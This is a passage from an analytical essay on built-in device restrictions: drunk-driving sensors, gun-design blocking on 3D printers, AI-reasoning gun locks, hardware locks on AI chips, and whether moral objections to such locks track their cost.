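where p is the share of drivers who are impaired, c is the share of those that the sensor catches, and f is the share of other drivers that it wrongly flags.

A sensor with one-tenth the error rates would miss 0.5 per cent of impaired drivers and wrongly flag 0.01 per cent of the others. It would make 995 correct refusals and about 100 false ones. A government could also reduce the share of false refusals by using the original sensor only on people more likely to drive drunk, as courts do with interlocks. If convicted drivers were impaired on one trip in 50, about 5 per cent of refusals would be false.

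| Sensor and drivers (per million trips) | Correct refusals | Missed refusals | False refusals | Share of refusals that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original sensor, 1 driver in 1,000 impaired | 950 | 50 | 999 | 51% |
| Tenfold better sensor, 1 in 1,000 impaired | 995 | 5 | 100 | 9% |
| Original sensor, 1 in 50 impaired | 19,000 | 1,000 | 980 | 5% |

The real share of impaired drivers is probably a little lower than one in a thousand. NHTSA's report cites estimates of 227 billion driving trips a year in the United States and 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving, or about one for every 1,800 trips. A system with 99.9 per cent accuracy would make about 227 million mistakes a year (0.1 per cent of 227 billion), well above the "millions to tens of millions" that the report warns of. The country has roughly 240 million licensed drivers, so that is close to one mistake per driver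 per year. Nearly all of these mistakes would be false refusals. The tenfold better sensor would reduce the rate to about one per driver per decade.

The mistakes would affect some drivers more than others. The device would seldom misjudge a driver who hadn't been drinking, but it might misjudge someone every week if they often drove home after two glasses of wine and had an unusually low blood-to-breath ratio. Trying again would not help that person much, because the second reading would be wrong for the same reason as the first.

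A sensor that is wrong half the time could still be worth having. Crashes involving a driver at or above the legal alcohol limit killed 12,429 people in 2023. If the original sensor prevented all those deaths, it would produce about 18,000 false refusals for each life saved, and the better sensor would produce about 1,800. Most of those refusals would make someone take a taxi or leave late, but a few would strand a person who was fleeing an attacker or driving a child to hospital. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much weight those few cases get and whether the car has an emergency override.

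Changing the rule can make the sensing easier. Companies with vehicle fleets often forbid their drivers any alcohol, with a practical cut-off of 0.02 per cent, so their sensors need only detect whether alcohol is present. The same cut-off in every private car would block many people who could lawfully drive.

### Gun parts from a 3D printer

A 3D printer builds an object in thin layers, following instructions that software generates from a digital design. People can use one to make a gun with no serial number. Fortune (2026) reports that in 2023 American police sent federal authorities nearly 27,500 privately made guns from crimes, up from about 1,600 six years earlier, though the figures do not show how many came from printers. In May 2026 New York passed a law that would require printers to screen each design and refuse to print guns. It was the first state to do so, according to Syracuse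 Law Review's *“Blueprint Blocking” is New York's New Battleground Against Ghost Guns*.

Copiers can recognize banknotes because central banks mark them, but someone who designs an illegal gun has no reason to add a mark that printers will reject. The printer could instead compare each file with a list of known gun designs. GNET cites a study that found more than 2,100 of them. The comparison takes the least computation when it uses a hash, a short code that a program computes from a file. Software that scans private photographs for known illegal images works similarly. Weinberg (2026), who once oversaw trust and safety at a large 3D-printing service, points out that a small change to the file changes the hash and leaves a working gun. Comparing shapes is also unreliable, because a program cannot easily tell which changes affect how a part works and which are decorative.

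Recognising a gun part that is on no list is harder still. Weinberg notes that even expensive engineering software, which can predict where a part will wear out, cannot identify what the part is for. A spring might belong in a door, a shock absorber or a catapult, and the switch for a gun's safety catch looks much like the switch for a door. A part's function depends on the parts around it, which someone can print on another day or buy in a hardware shop.

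Researchers have tried to train software to recognise guns. In an early attempt, *C3PO*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2018) turned a 3D printer's instructions into pictures of the finished object from three sides, so that an image classifier could stop the job before it began. They also designed a version that used cameras inside the printer and would classify the object with more confidence as the layers built up. They described their results as promising, but their hundreds of thousands of images showed only 22 objects, including pistols, toy guns, a cup and a horse, rotated to many angles. Success on those images is weak evidence that the software would recognise a gun that was not among them.

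The best recent figures come from Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generation and Mitigation of Harmful Geometry in Image-to-3D Models*. They studied AI models that turn a photograph into a printable 3D shape, and tested filters meant to block dangerous objects such as brass knuckles and gun frames. Ready-made image filters caught between 0 and 27.3 per cent of the harmful pictures. A classifier they trained for the task did far better overall, but it wrongly flagged 7.4 per cent of harmless objects that resembled harmful ones. Several filters combined let through less than 1 per cent of the harmful shapes, but wrongly blocked 11 per cent of the harmless ones.

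An 11 per cent false-refusal rate would be far too high for a printer. If one print in 10,000 were a gun part, a million prints would include 100 gun parts, and the filters would stop about 99 of them along with some 110,000 lawful objects. The true number of lawful objects stopped might be much lower, because the test included harmless objects that look like weapons, and most people print things like vases and brackets. But the test was also too easy in one way, because Liu and colleagues chose objects that look dangerous from the outside, and many small parts inside a gun don't.

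Human reviewers can correct some of these mistakes. The design-sharing website Thingiverse told Tom's Hardware that it would use AI to flag suspicious files and have a human decide whether to remove them. This works for a website because a wrongly flagged file can stay up until someone reviews it. If a printer relied on human review, its owner would have to wait for a decision before printing, and someone would have to pay the reviewer.

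California's law depends on the technology improving. An early version of the bill would have required the state to set acceptable rates of false refusals and missed refusals, according to a California Legislature analysis. The version that became law in September 2026 leaves the technical work to ASTM International, a private standards body. According to CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026), the state must check every three months, starting by July 2027, whether ASTM has published a standard for blocking guns. If it has, the state has two years to issue its own guidance or regulations, with minimum performance standards for printers. If there is still no standard in July 2029, the state can stop checking. The blocking technology would have to fail closed, which means that a printer could not start any job until an algorithm had cleared the file, under the definition quoted in GovBuddy's *AB 2047*.

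In *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement*, Stevenson (2026) argues that reliable detection is impossible and predicts that ASTM will therefore never publish a standard. His example is a hand drill, which looks somewhat like a gun; if printers allow drills, he argues, people will design guns that look like drills. This is a good reason to expect a filter to do worse in use than in tests, where nobody has redesigned the guns to get past it. It doesn't show that a standard is impossible, since ASTM could accept some mistakes. But with anything like the current error rates, it would have to accept either a great many false refusals or a filter that misses most guns.

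### Self-defence or murder

Even perfect object recognition would not be enough for a gun, because the same weapon can fire the same bullet at the same person in a murder or in lawful self-defence. In *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More*, Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021) propose having an AI control the lock and reason about whether a shot is ethical. They imagine the 2019 attack on a Walmart in El Paso, Texas, with their system in place. The AI recognises that the gunman in the car park is not defending himself, locks his rifle and alerts the police. If he then attacks people with a knife, the officers' guns, which have the same kind of AI, still fire.

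To tell the two shootings apart, the AI uses the doctrine of double effect, an old principle in ethics that permits some actions with both good and bad effects. Bringsjord and colleagues give it these conditions:

1. The action is not forbidden in itself.
2. Its good effects outweigh its bad ones by more than a set amount.
3. The person intends only the good effects and none of the bad ones.
4. The bad effects are not a means of achieving the good ones.
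5. If there are bad effects, the person would rather not have been in a situation that made the action necessary.

They wrote their rules in a formal logic with symbols for what people know, believe, want, intend and ought to do. A program called ShadowProver then searched for proofs. One rule forbids preventing another human from achieving their goals, unless the doctrine of double effect permits it. Killing someone is the extreme case, because it prevents the victim from achieving any of their goals.

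In the first simulation, a gunman is about to kill an innocent person. ShadowProver proved that the shot was forbidden, found no proof that double effect permitted it, and concluded that the gun must lock. This took less than a second on an Apple laptop. In the second simulation, a police officer is about to shoot the gunman to save four other officers. ShadowProver proved in three seconds that the gun must not lock.

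Three seconds is a long time in a gunfight, but Bringsjord and colleagues had done nothing to speed up the program, and a real system could start reasoning before anyone touched the trigger. The bigger problem is that a real gun would have to detect who was attacking whom and what each person intended, while ShadowProver was given those facts as inputs. The simulations show that a computer can draw the right conclusion from a correct description of a shooting, but they provide no evidence that a gun could produce that description.

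Bringsjord and colleagues accept that the AI would need this information. They say it must be able to find out what anyone using a weapon intends and whether the action is permissible, but they do not explain how it would find out the person's intention. In their El Paso story, the AI simply "rules out self-defense". A person who really was defending themselves would depend on the AI finding a proof in their favour. If the AI lacked a fact it needed, the gun would lock, so the person holding the gun bears the risk of missing information.

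People applying the conditions can also disagree about how to describe the facts. In the second simulation, the officer saves four colleagues by shooting the gunman, so the gunman's death might seem to be the means of saving them, which the fourth condition rules out. Defenders of the doctrine usually answer that stopping the gunman is the means and his death is a side effect. If a programmer instead described the death as the means, the gun would lock. The fifth condition is difficult for another reason, since it concerns what the officer would have preferred in circumstances that never arose. Bringsjord and colleagues found this condition hard to express in logic and left that for later work.

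They consider the objection that criminals could get guns from makers who leave the AI out, and reply that the AI need not be in the gun. In a city full of sensors, other systems could notice armed attackers on their way and stop them. That might be easier than judging intentions from inside a gun, but it would mean surveilling everyone in the city instead of restricting one device. They also say that AI could stop drunk driving "today" by shutting down an intoxicated driver's car. Five years later, NHTSA could not find a production car with a passive sensor able to do this, although blood alcohol is far easier to measure than intent.

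AI models that interpret images and speech have since become much better and could supply part of the missing description. A gun with a camera and a microphone could use one to recognise that it was pointing at a person, that the person was holding a knife, or that someone had shouted a threat. A language model could then translate the scene into the formal statements that ShadowProver needs, which programmers had to write by hand in 2021. That might be enough for a shooting like the one in El Paso, where a man opened fire on shoppers.

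Many killings are less clear. Suppose the camera shows two men shouting in a kitchen, and one of them has picked up a knife. He may be the attacker, or he may have picked it up because the other man, who has the gun, had threatened to kill him. Whether shooting him would be murder or self-defence may depend on what happened ten minutes earlier, when the gun was in a drawer. A jury can spend days on such a case, with witnesses and forensic evidence, and still get it wrong. A better model would make fewer mistakes about what is in front of the camera, but it could not recover events that the camera never recorded. An owner planning a murder could also stage the scene by shouting "drop the knife" at an unarmed person.

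Designers could use something visible as a proxy for intent. For example, a hunting rifle could use a camera to block shots at people. Hunters almost never have a lawful reason to shoot a person, so the lock would prevent many accidents and some murders while rarely blocking a lawful shot. But the same lock would make a handgun useless for self-defence.

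## Can a restriction survive an owner who wants it gone?

A camera lock on a hunting rifle is useful only if the owner can't easily remove it. This is harder to achieve than most computer security, which protects a machine's owner from outsiders. Someone who attacks a bank's server over the internet starts at a login page and never touches the hardware, while the owner of a restricted rifle or chip has the device and can buy a spare to practise on.

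Companies that sell games and other software face the same problem when customers try to bypass a licence check, which engineers call a man-at-the-end attack. *Design, Implementation, and Automation of a Risk Management Approach* (Basile, De Sutter and colleagues, 2023) describes attackers who control the whole machine and can inspect or change the software. According to the paper, practical protections are meant to slow these attackers down and make the attack more trouble than it is worth, rather than stop them completely.

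A restriction can therefore succeed without being unbreakable. Its success depends on how much money and effort it takes to remove, and on whether someone who has removed it once can easily and cheaply remove it from other devices.

### Layers of protection

Engineers usually begin with the firmware, since an owner who could rewrite it could delete the restriction. The manufacturer signs each version with a private key, and the chip checks the signature whenever it starts. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) also describes a protection that stops a chip from loading an older version, which might have a flaw that a later one fixed. Signed firmware can still contain mistakes, and someone with laboratory equipment can sometimes disturb a chip during the check so that it accepts unsigned code.

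The chip also needs a private key that its owner can't copy, for the same reason that location checks do. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a paper on protecting this kind of hardware, describes two attacks from 2025 that extracted secrets from protected processors by adding a device to the computer's memory. Guarding a data centre makes these attacks harder for outsiders, but not for a smuggler who runs the data centre.

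A chip with a safe key can attest to its software. When it starts, the hardware computes a short code from the programs it has loaded and signs the code with the key, and a remote regulator can compare the code with a list of approved versions. In 2025 this did not yet work across several GPUs at once, a serious limitation because developers train large models on thousands of chips. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a newer version that covers linked GPUs. But attestation only reveals changes to the software and doesn't prevent them, so an owner who has removed the restriction can stop sending reports and keep using the chip.

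None of these measures is much use if the owner can reach the checking circuits. Designers can seal the circuits in an enclosure that shows signs of tampering, which works if an inspector will come to look. Otherwise, the enclosure has to respond to tampering itself. For example, a fine conductive mesh in its walls changes electrical resistance when someone cuts it, and a battery-powered circuit then erases the key or permanently disables the chip. Such an enclosure is hard to build around an AI chip because the chip can give off 1,200 watts of heat, which has to escape through the walls. A false alarm could also destroy a chip worth tens of thousands of dollars. Petrie and Aarne think governments can probably defeat the best enclosures now available, but they could not estimate the cost per device.

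Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that evidence of tampering is enough, as it is for nuclear inspectors. That could work for a treaty whose members accept inspections, but not for a smuggled chip or a gun in a bedroom drawer, because no inspector will see them.

Finally, the device can require a permit that expires. A regulator can't rely on sending a smuggled chip a command to stop, because the owner can block the signal. If the chip needs regular permits to keep working, blocking signals only makes it stop sooner. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes building thousands of small circuits into each chip. Each circuit would work as follows:

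1. When the chip powers on, the circuit's allowance is zero.
2. The circuit generates a random number, which the owner passes to whoever issues the permits.
3. The issuer signs a permit for that number and sends it back.
4. The circuit checks the signature and increases its allowance.
5. Each operation uses up some of the allowance. When it reaches zero, the circuit stops doing its part of the chip's work, such as adding numbers or routing data.

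Ten thousand of these circuits would need about 400 million transistors, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion on an Nvidia H100. To free the chip, an attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the work they do. In the main design the circuits hold only the issuer's public key, so the chip contains no secret to steal. The most valuable target is then the issuer's private key, which a thief could use to write permits for every chip. Petrie suggests requiring several independent parties to cooperate to sign a permit. Ansari lists hardware off-switches among the mechanisms that still need research and have no working prototype.

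### Failing open and failing closed

Petrie's chip fails closed, meaning it stops working when a check fails. A restriction that has to bind the owner nearly always needs to work this way, because otherwise the owner could escape it by unplugging a cable. But honest owners also lose the use of their chips when a check fails by accident. If a $30,000 chip has a useful life of four years, each idle day wastes about $20 of its price, or $2 million across a data centre with 100,000 chips.

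That is expensive, but an operator can plan for it. Petrie suggests permits that last for days, which would give operators time to repair a broken connection or bring in new permits on a storage device. However, the allowance returns to zero whenever the power goes off, so a power cut during a network failure would leave the chips locked until new permits arrived.

A gun owner may need the gun within seconds and may die if it doesn't fire. In the Office of Justice Programs' *Baseline Specifications for Law Enforcement Service Pistols with Security Technology*, a working group of firearms experts asked for safety technology that would not compromise a police pistol's reliability. *Commenting period opens for LEO smart guns* (2016) reports that a draft also called for a low-battery indicator and no change to normal operating procedures. The indicator would prevent some failures, but for the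 rest these priorities favour a gun that still fires when its safety technology fails.

A police gun whose electronic lock releases when it fails could still be worth having, since someone who grabs the gun in a struggle has no time to disable the lock. A location-based restriction that fails the same way is much less useful, because the owner can remove the battery the night before.

How long the harm takes also matters. Training a leading AI model takes weeks or months, so a three-day permit is of little use to a smuggler. But a murder takes seconds, so if a gun stayed unlocked for even an hour after its last successful check, someone could unlock it at home and drive to a school before it locked again.

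Chips can also be slowed down instead of disabled. Ansari describes a scheme from the think tank RAND in which GPUs drop to 1 per cent of their normal performance when their permit expires. Ten thousand smuggled chips would then do the work of about 100, while an honest operator whose permit had lapsed could keep a few essential tasks running. It is hard to think of a similar mode for guns that would make them safe in a school and still useful for self-defence.

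### A chip that checks its own location

The most fully worked-out design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, which Petrie, Aarne and colleagues developed for ARIA, a British government research agency. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, simpler processor. This "guarantee processor" would sit between the chip and the outside world, where it could inspect the chip's data and instructions and block operations that broke a rule. Its design would be public so that rival governments could check it for hidden functions.

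Suppose a location-based restriction requires a chip in a Malaysian data centre to stay near a landmark server in Singapore. The guarantee processor applies delay-based verification in reverse, so it challenges the server and times the signed reply. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip runs normally until the next check is due. If the reply is late or never comes, the chip enters a restricted mode.

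Tracking shows only that a smuggled chip has stopped responding. With the restriction, a chip unpacked in Shenzhen would need at least 26 milliseconds to get a reply through optical fibre from Singapore, about 2,600 km away, so it would go into restricted mode unless it still held a valid permit from before the journey. Petrie's off-switch would erase that permit when the chip lost power.

The chip does the timing, so it could contact the server without identifying itself. That would make it harder for whoever runs the servers to single out one owner.

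An honest data centre would also end up in restricted mode if its connection failed for long enough. Petrie and colleagues suggest a minimum level of function that no one could take away, such as letting chips always work in small groups or run programs that regulators have already approved. But no one could then reliably repair flaws in that minimum, because owners who found a way to do prohibited work in restricted mode could refuse to install the fix.

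Chips raise the same problem of intent as guns, and better hardware would not solve it. Petrie and colleagues give the example of chips searching software for security flaws. The owner may want to repair the flaws or exploit them, but the computation is the same either way, so the guarantee processor can't distinguish between the two.

Petrie and Aarne sketched a development programme costing $10 million to $100 million. They thought companies could deploy the result within two to four years if it was easy to fit to existing hardware, though early versions would probably have weaker physical security. A firmware-only version could be deployed even sooner because it could run on some existing chips, but it would rely on whatever protection those chips already have.

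### Devices without the lock

Better locks can't prevent substitution, because even a perfect lock restricts only the devices that contain it. Someone who wants an unrestricted gun can keep an old one, import one or make one at home.

Old devices disappear only as fast as people replace them. If a law requires every new device to have the lock, then

share still unrestricted after n years = (1 − r)ⁿ

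where r is the share of all devices that owners replace each year. If they replace 5 per cent a year, the unrestricted share after 13 years is 0.95¹³, or about 51 per cent.

| Share replaced each year | Years until half are unrestricted | Years until a tenth are unrestricted |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13.5 | 45 |
| 10% | 6.6 | 22 |
| 30% | 1.9 | 6.5 |

The formula assumes that owners replace devices at random, including some that already have the lock. If they replaced the oldest first, replacing 5 per cent of devices a year would restrict half the stock in 10 years and all of it in 20. But people who want to avoid the restriction have a reason to keep their old devices longest. The unrestricted devices would then become concentrated among the people the restriction was meant to stop.

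For guns, even 5 per cent is probably too optimistic. A well-kept gun can work for a century, and most new guns add to the stock without replacing an old one. Americans own roughly 400 million guns and buy about 15 million new ones a year. If every new gun had a lock and nobody scrapped an old one, half of all guns would have locks after about 27 years.

AI chips go out of date much faster. Petrie and Aarne cite an Epoch AI analysis suggesting that a generation of chips stops being useful for the most advanced AI work 2.7 to 3.9 years after the next one appears. They add one to four years for manufacturers to change their designs, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. Growth in total computing power is a large part of the reason. Epoch AI found that the total for Nvidia's chips was doubling every 10 months. At that rate, today's chips would provide only about 8 per cent of the total in three years,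 even if nobody threw any away.

The chips also come from very few makers. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that Nvidia dominates their design and the Taiwanese company TSMC their manufacture, so a rule could cover most of the supply by binding a handful of companies. It could also leave ordinary electronics alone, because high-end AI chips made up less than 0.00025 per cent of all chips produced in 2023. People already make guns at home, but nobody can make a high-end AI chip that way.

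A government that can manufacture its own chips could leave the lock out, and the few companies that dominate the industry today may lose that position. Ansari warns that the most important mechanisms need 18 months to four years of development and another four years to spread. By then, other countries may have advanced chip industries of their own.

Old chips also remain useful in large numbers. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) describes how developers can now combine different kinds of hardware in one training run, so someone could secretly add unregistered old chips to registered new ones. Many existing chips can't receive the new mechanisms. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe adding location checks to firmware as a "tame" technical problem with a clear test of success. They consider it a "wicked" problem to verify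 that owners have retired obsolete chips, because that task is open-ended and needs constant adjustment.

### Are imperfect locks worth having?

McHale complained that criminals may ignore gun-free zones, and opponents of locks can similarly argue that a lock a determined person can defeat burdens only people who were never dangerous. Honest owners pay for the lock and put up with its false refusals, while a criminal buys an old gun or finds someone who can disable a new one. Software can make this worse, because one expert can write a program that defeats the lock and thousands of people can use it without understanding it.

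The blogger giovanh dislikes technical restrictions but thinks other opponents are too confident about getting around them. Until about 2012, iPhone owners could reliably remove Apple's limits on what software they ran. Apple kept improving its security, and by giovanh's reading, those limits can't be reliably removed from any iPhone released after 2018. Games consoles have also become harder to modify. The encryption on most video cables, which prevents people from recording films, works well enough that few people notice it. Even when a workaround exists, the extra effort puts many users off.

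These examples show that a lock can hold against millions of owners, but they come from companies that control the whole product, can update it over the internet and replace it every few years. A gun maker has few of these advantages. The owner of a locked gun has no reason to connect it to the internet, and owners might still be able to use a flaw found in 2030 to defeat the lock in 2060.

How much harm an imperfect lock prevents depends on who defeats it. If 2 per cent of owners would defeat it, and they are no more dangerous than other owners, the lock can prevent at most 98 per cent of the harm. If that 2 per cent would have caused half of the harm, it can prevent at most 50 per cent. The complaint that locks bind only the law-abiding assumes that the people who defeat them would have caused nearly all of the harm.

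Owners are unlikely to disable a device that prevents drunk driving. Few people plan to drive drunk, and someone leaving a bar at midnight is in a poor state to modify a car. A driver can defeat an interlock by getting a sober friend to blow into it, but the friend could usually drive instead. Mothers Against Drunk Driving counts 5.7 million blocked attempts. Some of those drivers may have found another car, but the count is evidence that many people don't bypass the device even when they want to drive.

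The complaint is more convincing for planned murder. Someone who spends weeks preparing an attack on a school has time to disable a lock or find a gun without one, and needs only one gun. A location lock might still stop a student who took a parent's gun that morning.

An AI smuggler has to defeat many more devices. Petrie's design is meant to protect groups of at least 10,000 chips against a secret project with a budget of about $1 billion. If removing the lock cost $10,000 a chip, unlocking 10,000 chips would cost $100 million, and the smuggler would also lose any chips that broke. A project with that budget could afford this, but each $30,000 chip would cost at least a third more. If someone found a flaw that software alone could exploit, the extra cost per chip would fall almost to zero.

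## What does it mean to say that moral objections track cost?

The claim that moral objections track cost implies that most objections to device locks would fade if engineers built locks that were cheap, accurate and hard to remove. Before testing this prediction, it helps to settle whose costs the claim is about, and whether it describes how people react or what they ought to think.

### Whose costs?

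A restriction has costs for both the enforcer, who pays for inspectors, servers and court cases, and innocent users, who put up with false refusals, searches and a higher price for the device. Lessig (2006) refers to both kinds of cost in *Code version 2.0*, a book on how software regulates behaviour, when he describes searches that technology has made inexpensive "for both the government and the innocent".

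A restriction's cost to the government and its burden on users can vary independently. If a government required every gun owner to buy a crude lock that disables guns near schools, it would spend very little, but people living near schools would lose the use of their guns. If it instead hired engineers to check every 3D-printing job within a minute, hobbyists would hardly notice the delay, but the government would spend an enormous amount on wages.

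A neighbour whose gun won't fire has the same complaint whether enforcing the rule costs the state a million dollars or nothing. The complaint might even grow as enforcement gets cheaper, because the government could then afford to restrict more things. So the claim is most plausible when it concerns the costs to innocent people. (Some of the enforcer's savings do reach them, as taxpayers.)

The claim that moral objections track cost is also testable only if "cost" is limited to things someone could measure without first asking who objects, such as money, time, blocked lawful uses and exposed private information. Danaher and Sætra (2023), in *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change*, include moral costs, such as damage to a person's values or integrity, which suits their aim of explaining how technology affects choices. But if an insult to someone's dignity counts as a cost, every objection tracks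 cost by definition.

### Three readings of the claim

Even with the costs settled, people can mean three different things by the claim:

- **Descriptive reading:** people object less to a restriction when its costs fall, and more when they rise.
- **Justifying reading:** costs are the only good reason to object.
- **No-principles reading:** people who object are not applying any fixed moral principle.

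The descriptive reading could be true even if the justifying reading is false, because people give up objections for bad reasons as well as good ones. An essay published by IEET, a think tank, discusses an example from the philosopher David Morrow. Overfishing is hard with a rod and easy with industrial equipment, so better equipment leads fishermen with ordinary preferences to take more fish than the stock can sustain. If they also stopped disapproving of huge catches, the easier fishing would explain why, but it wouldn't make overfishing right.

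Someone could also accept the justifying reading and reject the no-principles reading. A person who objects only because of the costs to innocent people must think those costs matter and have some idea of how much. This view is a moral principle, and it can stay the same while the costs change.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen made a general version of this argument in a 2003 article. Bertram (2003), in *Cohen on facts and principles*, sets out its premises, which are roughly as follows:

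1. If a fact supports a principle, there is an explanation of why it does.
2. The explanation relies on a more basic principle, which a person could go on holding even if the fact turned out to be false.
3. If the more basic principle depends on a fact too, the same question arises again, but the questions soon end at a principle that depends on no facts.

Suppose a neighbour thinks the government should not require school locks, because they disable guns in nearby houses. Perhaps the neighbour objects to this because people should be able to defend themselves at home. If the locks became perfectly accurate, the neighbour would still believe that, but it would no longer be a reason to oppose them. The belief might in turn rest on the fact that the police take ten minutes to arrive. That fact matters only if it is wrong to leave people helpless against an attacker, and no discovery about locks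 or police would undermine that principle.

According to *Cohen on Rescuing Justice from the Facts (ch.6)* (2009), Cohen's argument applies only to people who have "a clear grasp" of their principles and of why they hold them. Someone who dislikes the lock but can't say why may not have a principle at all. Bertram adds that the argument has little to offer moral particularists, who doubt that moral judgement consists of applying general principles. *On the meta-ethical status of constructivism* objects that Cohen describes how principles fit together logically, but not how to justify them. So Cohen has not refuted the no-principles reading for everyone. But a person who argues from costs in general terms still needs to explain why those costs matter, and the explanation will probably contain a principle.

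People can also adjust an everyday standard to its cost without deciding whether there is a fixed morality as well. *The Economic Perspective On Moral Standards* (Alexander, 2018) compares the standard for being a "good person" to a price that society sets to get as much effort as possible. Alexander gave little to charity while the obligation seemed unlimited, then pledged 10 per cent of income after meeting a group who agreed that this was enough. Alexander applies the same thinking to eating less meat, but allows that there may be an objective morality under which this compromise is wrong.

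### A restriction with two prices

Suppose a town wants to prevent shootings and can measure harms and burdens on a single scale. It is considering two restrictions, each of which would prevent harm worth 5,000 and, for simplicity, cost nothing to enforce. The blunt one is a ban on handguns, which would burden innocent users by 20,000. The targeted one is an accurate lock, which would burden them by 1,200.

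A cost-benefit reasoner subtracts the burden from the benefit:

ban: 5,000 − 20,000 = −15,000

lock: 5,000 − 1,200 = +3,800

This person rejects the ban and accepts the lock.

Another resident believes the state must not take or disable the property of people whom nobody has found guilty or dangerous. This is a side constraint, a moral limit that holds no matter how large the benefits of crossing it. The ban and the lock both violate it, so this resident rejects both without weighing their costs and benefits.

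A third resident holds a proportionality principle, on which a restriction is acceptable only if its burdens are not excessive for the good it does. Suppose "excessive" means more than half of the good. The ban's burden is four times the good and the lock's is 0.24 times, so this resident rejects the ban and accepts the lock, as the cost-benefit reasoner does. The two would disagree about a cruder lock with a burden of 3,000, which is less than the good it does but more than half of it.

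| Restriction | Burden on innocent users | Cost-benefit reasoner | Proportionality principle (limit of half) | Side constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handgun ban | 20,000 | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| Crude lock | 3,000 | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| Accurate lock | 1,200 | Accept | Accept | Reject |
| Perfect lock | 0 | Accept | Accept | Reject |

All three residents reject the ban, so a poll about it could not tell them apart. Suppose engineers then turn the crude lock into the accurate one. The resident with the proportionality principle stops objecting, and a pollster would record a moral objection that disappeared when the cost fell. But that resident held the same principle throughout, so a changed verdict can't show that a person had no principle.

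Pogge, another philosopher who has written about Cohen's argument, distinguishes principles that refer to facts in their content from principles that apply only if certain facts hold. The proportionality principle refers to burdens, so what it permits depends on how large they are. It can still be fundamental, and Pogge thinks Cohen would probably accept fundamental principles of this sort.

The opposite mistake is to invent a principle afterwards. An observer can say that a resident's limit on burden was half the benefit all along if the resident accepts the accurate lock, or a fifth if the resident rejects it. A commenter on Bertram's post made a similar complaint about Cohen, that a principle adds no support if it merely codifies inferences people already make. An observer can avoid this by working out the limit from some cases and testing it on others. Someone who accepts a speed limiter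 whose burden is 0.4 times its benefit, but rejects the gun lock at 0.24, can't be applying a single limit to both.

Some side constraints would also allow a better lock. Suppose a resident holds that the state must never stop an innocent person from firing in self-defence. That forbids the crude lock, but not a perfect one that never blocks a lawful shot, so lowering the burden to zero would change this resident's verdict too. Raising the benefit would change only the verdict of the resident with the proportionality principle. If the crude lock prevented harm worth 50,000, its burden would be only 0.06 times the good, and that resident would accept it. The resident with the constraint would still refuse it if it would block even one lawful shot.

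The example can also include what the enforcer spends. If the accurate lock needed 4,500 of public money, the cost-benefit reasoner would reject it, since 5,000 − 1,200 − 4,500 = −700. If it needed only 500, the total would be +3,300 and they would accept it. Cheaper enforcement would not change the judgment of the resident with the original side constraint, or of the one with the proportionality principle if that principle counts only burdens on lawful users.

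American free-speech law contains something like a proportionality principle. In 1957 the Supreme Court struck down a Michigan law that kept books from adults because the books might corrupt children. Lessig's *Reading the Constitution in Cyberspace* (1996) argued that such rulings depend on how precisely a law can separate children from adults. If separating them becomes very cheap, a law can require it without sacrificing much of the adults' freedom. Lessig found that Playboy's website already made visitors fill in a form about themselves for advertisers, so checking their ages would be a small extra step. In 2025 the Court upheld a Texas law that makes pornographic websites verify visitors' ages, and treated the burden on adults as incidental. This fits Lessig's prediction, and the Court did not have to give up the idea that adults' speech deserves protection.

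### Lessig's worm

Unlike the residents in the example, who know exactly which principle they hold, real people may never have had to work out theirs, because for most of history the things they might object to occurred together.

Lessig shows this with an imaginary computer worm, a program that spreads between computers by itself. In the 1996 version it looks for pirated software, and in the 2006 version the FBI sends it to find a stolen classified document. The worm searches the whole disk of every computer it reaches. If it finds the document, it reports this to the FBI, and otherwise it deletes itself. It doesn't slow the computer down, and the owner never learns it was there.

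The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, adopted in 1791, forbids unreasonable searches. It was a response to general warrants, which let the king's officers ransack people's homes without suspecting anyone in particular. The worm also searches everybody without suspicion, but it doesn't break down doors, reveal the contents of people's letters, or burden anyone who is innocent. Nobody could search that way in 1791, so the framers never had to say whether they objected to the lack of suspicion or to the burden. Lessig calls this a latent ambiguity, because new technology gives at least two meanings to a rule that once had one clear meaning.

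In the later book, Lessig describes three values that the amendment might protect:

| What the rule protects | Would it allow the worm? |
|---|---|
| Freedom from burdensome searches | Yes, since innocent people notice nothing |
| Dignity, which a search without good reason offends | No, even if the owner never finds out |
| Limits on what the state can punish, because evidence is hard to get | Perhaps, if the worm looks only for crimes the state may properly punish |

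The last of these comes from the legal scholar William Stuntz. In the eighteenth century, a government that couldn't search private papers or force people to testify would have struggled to prosecute anyone for sedition. Lessig points out that people with any of these values could have supported the amendment, since a general search violated all of them. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses the term "incompletely theorized agreement" when people agree on a rule but not on the reason for it.

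Lessig saw two of these values conflict while riding with the police in Washington. Officers were holding three young men against a wall because they had been near a car when its alarm went off. One of them, who looked no older than seventeen, shouted that he had never done anything illegal and that this happened to him all the time. His friend told him to calm down because it would be over in a minute. A faster stop would have reduced the burden the friend had in mind, but the first young man was objecting to being treated as a criminal, however long the stop lasted.

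Lessig then changes the example so that it resembles a device restriction. The FBI needs a warrant to use the worm, but the law requires every computer to be built so that the worm can get in. Nearly everyone's computer therefore has a feature that will never be used against them. Similarly, if the law required every gun to contain a list of forbidden zones, an owner who never took the gun near one would not notice the list. If a burden is the only legitimate ground for complaint, that owner has almost nothing to complain about, but an owner who cares about dignity might still resent having a restriction designed for criminals built into the gun.

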